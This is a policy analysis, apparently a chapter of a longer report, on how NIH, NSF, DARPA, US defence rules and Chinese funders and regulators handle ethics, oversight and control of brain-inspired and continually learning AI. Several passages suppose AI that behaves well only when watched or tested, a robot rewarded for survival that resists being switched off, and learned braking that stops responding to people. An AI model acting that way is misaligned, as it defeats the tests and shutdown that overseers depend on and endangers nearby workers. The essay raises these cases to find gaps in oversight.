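The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *The BRAIN Initiative and Neuroethics* (2019), a roadmap by an expert subgroup, raises the first principle when discussing gene transfer and treatments that alter brain activity. The principle could also cover a dangerous AI.

The subgroup wanted ethicists to work with research teams, in some cases from the first hypothesis to the use of the results. It also suggested raising spending on ethics towards 5 percent of the program's budget, the minimum share that the Human Genome Project had to spend. It stressed that neuroethics is not a set of rules or a way to enforce them.

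NIH has invited applications specifically for neuroethics research since 2017. In one call, reproduced on the website G2Xchange, NIH asks teams from several disciplines to study the main ethical issues raised by brain research and the resulting technologies. A study of how to control brain-inspired AI could fit that description.

### Implants, privacy and brain tissue

The advisers' work on implants shows what they do well. Doctors already treat some people with epilepsy by stimulating the brain through electrodes. Newer devices would monitor the brain and adjust the stimulation automatically. The 2019 subgroup asked how much control patients should have over the settings, who is responsible for the effects and how to protect the device from hackers. In 2022 NIH held a workshop on what researchers owe people with implants after a trial ends. For instance, a patient may still need a new battery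 after the manufacturer has closed.

Privacy is a concern even when a study involves no surgery. A brain scan might one day reveal that a healthy volunteer is likely to develop Alzheimer's disease decades later, which could affect her job or insurance. The subgroup warned that existing legal protection was inadequate. As scanners become more portable, the same concern arises outside hospitals. In May 2025 the program's director, John Ngai, drew attention to an ethics guide and checklist for portable scanners (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025).

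The subgroup also asked what features organoids, small lab-grown clumps of human brain cells, would need before they deserved moral protection. Animal models raise a similar question. Scientists have given rhesus monkeys a human version of a gene involved in brain development. Monkeys whose brains more closely resemble ours are more useful for research, but experiments on them are harder to justify.

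The questions about implants come closest to AI safety, because they concern a machine that acts by itself and that its user may be unable to overrule. A reviewer could ask the same questions about a robot with a brain-inspired control system. The subgroup's five main findings cover cooperation with ethicists, resources for ethics research, animal and tissue models, data, and uses outside medicine, but they do not apply the implant questions to such robots. The subgroup discussed machine learning mainly as a tool for analysing data, and warned that the analysis might reveal more about volunteers than they had agreed to share.

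### When the advisers turned to AI

The working group held a session on AI in August 2024. One speaker was Patrick Mineault, who published his case for using neuroscience in AI safety later that year. The NIH summary of the meeting, *Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2024), lists the ethical issues he raised. The list includes models too large to understand, fairness, data security and unequal access, but not loss of control. Members suggested a code of conduct and an update of the guiding principles for research that uses AI. Such an update might not cover research that produces AI.

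In January 2026 the NIH BRAIN Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group discussed foundation models trained on brain data. According to the initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026), one such model, BrainLM, was trained on nearly 80,000 fMRI recordings, or about 6,700 hours, and can predict a person's age and signs of anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

The members considered what should happen if a volunteer withdrew consent after a model had been trained on their scan. Deleting the scan from the database would not remove what the model had learned from it. Josue Ortega Caro of Yale University, a guest speaker who presented BrainLM, warned that users might be able to reconstruct private data from a model. Ortega Caro also warned that a model trained mostly on healthy people might make biased predictions about patients.

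These problems would exist even in a perfectly aligned model.

### The NeuroAI workshop and the plan that followed

NIH's NeuroAI workshop in November 2024 attracted participants from 48 countries. Its panel of funders included the defence and energy departments, the private Simons Foundation and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Participants hoped for "dynamic connectomes" that would show how a brain's connections change over time, and for digital twins that would lead to new hypotheses. The study that won the best poster prize used machine learning to find the brain mechanisms of aggression. Byrnes wants much more research on innate drives like this, though anyone who copied aggression into a robot would have to be very careful.

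In its summary of the workshop, the NIH BRAIN Initiative makes ethics the subject of one of three closing recommendations and names privacy, agency and identity as the concerns. It discusses safety in connection with bringing devices to patients but does not mention misuse. NIH staff later listed misuse among the concerns that participants had raised across several events, including this workshop, so participants may have discussed it there. The Initiative's blog post about the workshop, *Bridging Brains and AI*, does not mention ethics.

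A plan from August 2025 is better evidence of NIH's priorities, because it has a section on risks. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025) proposes a ten-year NeuroAI program to develop, among other things, neuromorphic systems that keep learning and "embodied intelligence". The risks it describes are:

- difficulty in turning biological principles into efficient computing
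- incomplete data for checking models
- settling too early on a few approaches
- threats to privacy and consent, such as AI that infers sensitive facts about people from their brain data

The plan's risk section lists things that might go wrong, but it does not mention an AI that pursues the wrong goals or resists correction. The planning group names 12 areas of expertise among its members, including neuroethics and neuromorphic engineering but not AI safety.

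The omission could affect which systems NIH funds. In the first two years, NIH would support many small projects. In years three to five, panels would select the most promising for their biological relevance, energy efficiency, potential to grow and medical value. Suppose one team built a controller that kept learning after its tests, and another a slightly less efficient one that engineers could lock. The first would win on those criteria. NIH could change this by adding a safety test to the selection, before it funds larger versions in the final phase.

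Parts of the plan could support such a test. It commits to considering ethics from the start, notes the benefits of interpretable AI, and calls for the neuroethics team to address the "unique concerns of adaptive learning systems". It also says that regulation of neuromorphic medical devices is underdeveloped, especially for devices that change over time. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2025), advisers discussing the plan asked NIH to test AI models throughout their development and to make sure that ethics was put into practice.

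### Ethics in "NeuroAI and Beyond"

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a roadmap by Anthony Zador and colleagues, came out of another federal workshop, which NSF held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and program managers. It covers "Ethics and safety" in one paragraph, among the conditions the field needs to succeed. The paragraph goes further than NIH's list of risks, warning that AI designed to model emotions could manipulate people and that regulators will find it hard to certify robots that keep learning. Zador and his colleagues want researchers to set safeguards now, while the field is small.

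They also include safety measures in the research agenda itself, at three time horizons.

| Horizon | Learning and autonomy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Robots that keep adjusting how they handle objects and terrain | Sensors that make a robot pull back before it does damage |
| 5 to 10 years | Groups of robots that share what they learn | Formal guarantees for the lower levels of a robot's control system |
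| 10 to 20 years | Robots that work independently among people and learn continuously | Robots that can recognise and learn the ethical and safety features of their actions |

Formal guarantees are the most promising idea in the table. They follow the layered design of the nervous system, in which the spinal cord pulls a hand away from a flame without input from the brain. In a robot, the lower layer would be fixed and simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it, while the upper layer would learn. For example, the lower layer might prevent an arm from pressing with more than 50 newtons, regardless of the upper layer's commands. In the warehouse robot whose brakes stopped responding to people, engineers could put the braking rule in the fixed layer, where learning could not weaken it.

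Such a guarantee covers only the harm that engineers anticipate and can express as a rule. For example, a robot that obeys a limit on how hard it presses could still unplug a smoke alarm. The timetable is also a problem because robots would start learning continuously several years before the formal guarantees were ready.

The last row comes closer to Byrnes's subject. Zador and colleagues think that robots may need internal goals like those of animals, and point out that toddlers discover that hurting others has consequences. A child who stops hitting his sister may have come to care about her, or may only have learned not to do it in front of his parents. A robot could just as easily learn only to avoid hurting people while it is being watched. The agenda doesn't explain how the robot's designers would tell the difference, although Zador and colleagues recognise that current AI can imitate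 empathy without having it.

### Defence and intelligence programs

DARPA has had a separate panel advise it on the ethical, legal and social issues of its brain research. The 2019 subgroup wanted civilian ethicists to work more closely with this panel, but secrecy made that difficult. The subgroup also compared eight settings in which people might scan or stimulate brains, and found that DARPA was already funding research to enhance healthy soldiers. It could not tell whether interrogators used brain scans, because the military had not revealed the extent of its methods.

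The subgroup proposed that, at a minimum, the public should be able to see the ethical framework and procedures that officials used to judge a project, even if the project itself had to remain secret. It also reported that the BRAIN Initiative had no formal training on dual use in 2019. The Human Brain Project had already published its opinion on the subject by then.

None of this shows what DARPA and IARPA required of the SyNAPSE and MICrONS teams. Any terms on ethics or AI safety would be in the programs' solicitations and contracts, so the absence of such terms from NIH's documents is not evidence that there were none. The same is true of the two agencies' current brain-inspired programs.

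The Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons would apply only at a later stage, such as if engineers put a brain-inspired chip in an armed drone. They do not cover a research chip such as TrueNorth or a map of a mouse's brain, because neither is a weapon. The department issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012, four years after SyNAPSE began, and revised it in January 2023.

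| What the drone does | How the 2023 directive treats it |
|---|---|
| Carries no weapon and uses the chip to navigate | Outside the directive |
| Attacks a target that an operator has selected | A semi-autonomous weapon, which normally needs no special senior review |
| Selects and attacks targets without further human action | An autonomous weapon, which senior officials must review before development and again before use, with some exceptions |

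All weapons under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch the drone.

The directive also requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. This is a sensible answer to continual learning, but it conflicts with the reason for using a chip that learns in the field. If the connections in the drone's chip changed on every flight and a full test took two weeks, the drone could fly about twice a month. The department could lock the connections after testing, but then the drone would no longer adapt to new conditions. Repeated tests would also be of little help against the kind of system Byrnes fears, one that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

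### After the budget cuts

At least part of the neuroethics work continued through the steep cuts of 2024 and 2025. The working group met in May and August 2025 and in January 2026, and planned another meeting for August 2026. McGuire joined as co-chair during this period. NIH still promised to study how its new research affects autonomy, privacy, safety and fairness as the work proceeded, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025).

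Online meetings cost little, though, so they are weak evidence about the research grants. The subgroup's target of 5 percent would be about $21 million a year at the program's $429 million budget for fiscal 2026, far more than the Human Brain Project spent on ethics. NIH's summaries of its 2025 and 2026 advisory meetings don't include a figure for what the program actually spends on ethics.

The whole program had 11 open funding opportunities in January 2026 and expected seven more, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting* (2026). NIH had also begun to publish topics of special interest, including one on NeuroAI and brain data and another encouraging bioethics research that builds trust in medical science. Scientists apply for these through NIH's general grant announcements. They can still propose ethics research this way, but the topics do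 not show how many ethics proposals NIH will fund.

Agencies have also continued to cooperate in a reduced form. In June 2025 the BRAIN Initiative held a meeting to set up an informal NeuroAI group with NSF, DARPA and other agencies. Its plan postpones a more formal coalition until the budget is clearer. The informal group's stated purpose is to coordinate the agencies' research, but it could also compare their safety requirements.

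The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Department of Commerce, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, is the federal body best placed to examine the resulting systems. NIH's NeuroAI plan does not list it among the program's partners, but the center could have examined a brain-inspired system without NIH. It could test a converted language model such as SpikingBrain much as it would any other chatbot, but a robot that kept learning on a neuromorphic chip would need repeated tests.

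## How Chinese programs and regulators handle safety

Chinese rules apply to AI earlier in development than the EU's AI Act, which exempts most laboratory research. A Chinese university or company needs an ethics committee's approval before it starts developing a risky AI system. This requirement comes from general research rules, and the China Brain Project's own terms hardly mention AI. The strictest rules for AI products mainly cover the content chatbots produce for the public.

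### What the brain project asks of applicants

The project's call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), has one paragraph on ethics. Scientists who study people or use human genetic material must obey the laws and guidelines on biosecurity, genetic resources, medical research and embryonic stem cells. Those who experiment on animals must pass an animal welfare review. The paragraph sets no requirements for a team that builds a robot without experimenting on people or animals.

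The same call funded four topics involving systems that keep learning or act on their own, the kind of AI that worries Byrnes.

| Topic | What the team has to develop | Some measures of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that learn in use | A brain-inspired chip that trains a spiking network while it runs | Handles three types of learning task |
| Adaptable spiking networks | A network that learns new tasks without forgetting old ones | Performs at most 2% worse than a conventional network, on less power |
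| Reinforcement learning | Methods that keep learning in a changing environment, as a step towards general AI | Beats the best published methods by at least 5% |
| Autonomous unmanned systems | Robots that complete tasks in unfamiliar places, alone or in groups | Completes a whole task on battery power |

None of the measures for these topics covers whether people can correct or stop the system. The call's aims do include robustness and robots that can survive in an uncooperative environment. Survival is a sensible aim for a machine that has to cross rough ground or compete with other robots. But if engineers rewarded survival, the robot might resist being switched off, as an AI with Zhu's values might.

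The call also funds some of the neuroscience that Byrnes considers most useful for safety. One topic is how animals and people weigh altruism against self-interest, and which brain mechanisms they share. The call treats this as basic science and does not connect it to the work on robots.

The 2026 terms are slightly broader. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (2026) tells applicants whose work involves "science and technology ethics" or "science and technology safety" to study the subject, follow the relevant rules and attach any documents the call requires. Its examples of safety are biosafety and information security. An AI that resisted correction might also count, but applicants would have to identify that risk themselves. The state laboratory for brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence opened seven topics to outside researchers in 2026, none of which is about safety.

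China's separate national AI project makes a clearer commitment. Its call, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), lists a fairly complete set of AI laws and ethical norms among the project's overall goals, along with world leadership in AI. Officials may see AI governance as that project's job. If so, the brain project could fund a robot with a brain-inspired chip while the AI project handled the work on governing AI.

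### One word for safety and security

The 2026 terms use *anquan* (安全) for "safety", a word that also means "security". It covers protection against accidents, hackers and threats to the state. The usual Chinese term for "AI safety" can thus mean keeping AI under human control, protecting it from attack or preventing a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter issue about a Chinese think tank's report, translates the word as "safety/security".

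Translators who have to choose between "safety" and "security" can mislead readers either way. A rule titled "AI safety" in English may be mostly about censorship, and one titled "AI security" may contain a passage on loss of control. The risks a document lists and the tests it requires are a better guide to what it covers than its title.

### Ethics review before research begins

The main general rules are the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. They apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. A review normally works as follows:

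1. The project leader assesses the risks. If the work involves people, animals or personal data, or could endanger health, public order or the environment, the leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee.
2. The committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. At least five attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must approve the project.
3. If the project is on a national list of sensitive work, officials appoint at least five outside experts to examine the committee's decision. Two-thirds of them must also approve.
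4. The committee checks on the project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end the work.

The list has seven entries. Three concern new species, human stem cells in animal embryos, and changes to human reproductive cells. The others bear on brain technology and AI:

- clinical studies of implanted brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness
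- systems that merge people with computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

These committees have more power than the Human Brain Project's dual-use group, which could only advise. Anyone who starts work without the required approval can face penalties. But most members of a committee may work for the organisation whose project they are judging. A five-member meeting needs four votes to approve a project, so four colleagues could outvote the only outsider. The expert panel reduces this problem for work on the national list.

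Brain-computer interfaces also have their own guidelines, *脑机接口研究伦理指引* (2024), written by the AI subcommittee of China's national ethics committee. The guidelines define an interface as a closed loop that includes the learning software, which gives reviewers reason to examine the software as well as the device. The science ministry published them "for reference" only, and the binding duty to seek outside approval comes from the 2023 list.

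In March 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued a version of the review rules specifically for AI. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), committees must now ask:

- whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation
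- whether its developers have plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies

Committees must also check that developers keep records that let people trace what happened at each stage. These checks test oversight more directly than the Human Brain Project's annual page on ethics or the eight NIH principles. Committees using them would catch a robot with no off switch, but might miss one that behaved well only while people were watching.

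The AI rules keep the last three entries of the 2023 list but also contain an exemption. A project may skip the outside experts if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided those rules include ethical requirements. The industry ministry's science and technology department (2026) explains that the exemption reduces the burden on companies. The exemption could also allow a review designed for online content to replace an assessment of whether people can control the system.

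It is too early to tell how strictly committees will apply the AI rules. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot program in provinces and cities with national AI innovation zones to develop practical review methods. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the growing risks that prompted the program.

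### Loss of control in AI regulation

Chinese regulators discuss the possibility that people will lose control of AI. In September 2024, TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, describes the framework as voluntary and notes that it covers loss of human control as well as bias, misinformation and help with making weapons.

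TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), it sorts risks into more precise categories and adds principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that it also covers an AI system's whole life cycle, while the first version mainly listed risks. Covering the whole life cycle suits a system that keeps learning, but developers are not required to follow the framework.

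Developers have much less choice about the security standard for generative AI, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Before launching a public chatbot, a company has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, the standard covers 31 main risks. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability.

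According to IAPS, an early draft of the technical document behind the national standard mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The standard's first draft left these risks out.

China has both a voluntary framework and a standard that companies must meet, which helps explain a disagreement among people who study Chinese policy. Sheehan has argued that the official meaning of "AI safety" is widening to include dangers to humanity's survival, a view that fits the voluntary framework. Alex Colville of China Media Project replies that the Party's first priority is still political control, which fits the mandatory standard. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave only stock answers about the government's good work, and the third suggested some programs but also praised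 official efforts.

Public testing has narrowed too. In April 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, introduced a safety benchmark that checked whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. ChinAI reports that the update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety still warns of "value alignment lapses".

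Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further. In July 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a method for managing the most serious risks and an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory also used testing software from the UK's AI safety institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. No rule described here would require SpikingBrain's makers to submit it to the same tests.

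### Builders who also work on safety

Some of the people who warn about advanced AI in China are also building it. Zeng Yi runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also founded the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). "Superalignment" refers to aligning AI far more capable than people. Zeng also sits on a national committee for AI governance.

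Zeng's plan to combine built-in empathy with outside oversight suggests the direction of the institute's work. The profile does not name the institute's funders, and the institute does not seem to have published a budget, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on the bodies that fund brain-inspired AI.

Zeng also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It began work in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Meinhardt and Webster point out in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* that its Chinese name, which means "development and safety research network", puts development first.

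CnAISDA is a network with Tsinghua University as its hub. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also works on brain emulation. AI Frontiers lists Zeng under his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so Zeng himself is the clearest link between CnAISDA and the Beijing institute. In 2025 the network had no staff or budget of its own, and its main job was to represent China abroad. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity's survival, but CnAISDA was not set up to test whether a system had crossed one.

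Like Zeng, Pan Gang, whose team at Zhejiang University developed the Darwin neuromorphic chips, has taken an interest in these questions. In a discussion of the ethics of brain-computer intelligence in *Brain, Cognition and Society*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) mention the fear that AI's values will not match people's, and call for an ethical framework covering research, use and governance.

This overlap has advantages. The Human Brain Project's ethics staff relied on scientists to report concerns and often struggled to get them to do so. Someone who builds the systems can notice a problem much earlier and change the design. Other engineers may also take a warning more seriously when it comes from a colleague who understands their work.

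Zeng has a conflict of interest because he could define safety in a way that favours his own designs. He believes that AI needs a sense of self and brain-like empathy to be safe. If his institute turned that belief into a national test, brain-inspired systems would start with an advantage that experiments have not yet justified. He would also find it awkward to recommend stopping research that his own students depend on. There is no sign that he has misused his position. His laboratory even published the vat experiment, in which the empathy method did not depend on spiking neurons.

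Chinese ethics rules deal with part of this conflict. Committee members must withdraw from cases in which they have an interest and cannot join the expert panel that examines their own committee's decision. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2022) put its own ethics committee in charge of ethics across its institutes, including the one where Zeng works. The withdrawal rules also cover only individual projects, not who should decide what counts as safe AI. One solution would be for researchers with no stake in brain-inspired AI to design the tests, while builders such as Zeng explain how their systems work.

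### A robot that learns after release

Suppose a university team wins a brain project grant to develop a warehouse robot with a neuromorphic chip, and a company later sells the robot. The chip keeps adjusting its connections while the robot works, as in the robot whose brakes stopped responding to people after it bumped into a shelf six times.

| Stage | Main rules | Who checks that people can still stop the robot? |
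|---|---|---|
| The team applies for a grant | The brain project's funding terms | Nobody, unless the applicants raise the issue |
| The team develops it in simulation | The 2026 AI ethics rules | The university's committee and, if the robot is highly autonomous, outside experts |
| The team tests it among workers | The same rules, and those for research on people | The committee, which must also protect the workers |
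| The company sells it | Ordinary product and workplace safety laws | Depends on the tests those laws require |
| It keeps learning in a customer's warehouse | The same laws, and possibly continued ethics review | Perhaps nobody |

The team would probably need outside approval because the robot makes its own decisions near people. This approval is a strong safeguard and comes at the right time, while engineers can still change the design. The experts could ask the team to lock the connection between the person detector and the brakes.

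It is less clear who must report changes in the risks after the sale, because the ethics rules apply to research, development and similar activities. If the company collected data and sent out updates, it might still count as developing the robot and would then have to report any such change. A customer who only used the robot would probably not have to, even though the robot's behaviour was changing on the customer's premises.

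A review every six months could also come too late. If the robot bumped into a shelf once a week, its brakes would stop responding to people in the sixth week, and the next review might be 20 weeks away. The company would need to test each customer's robot between reviews, or at least get a warning when an important connection changed.

The rules for online AI would not fill the gap. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain that the rules on recommendation algorithms cover scheduling and decision-making software only when a company uses it to provide information over the internet. They would therefore not cover a robot that moves boxes.

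If the company added a chatbot and offered it to the public, it would have to register the chatbot and test it with thousands of questions. Those tests could show whether the chatbot gave forbidden answers, but not whether the robot would stop for a worker. If officials decided that registration covered the whole product, the 2026 rules could exempt the robot from outside review. Officials could prevent this by applying the exemption only to the chatbot.

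A more general system could also avoid outside review if its developers had not yet chosen a use for it, because the national list covers autonomous systems meant for situations with risks to safety or health. This could happen with a general learning method, like those in the brain project's reinforcement learning topic. The developers' own committee could still review the work, but outside experts might not see it until someone put the method into a robot, which would be too late for the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.
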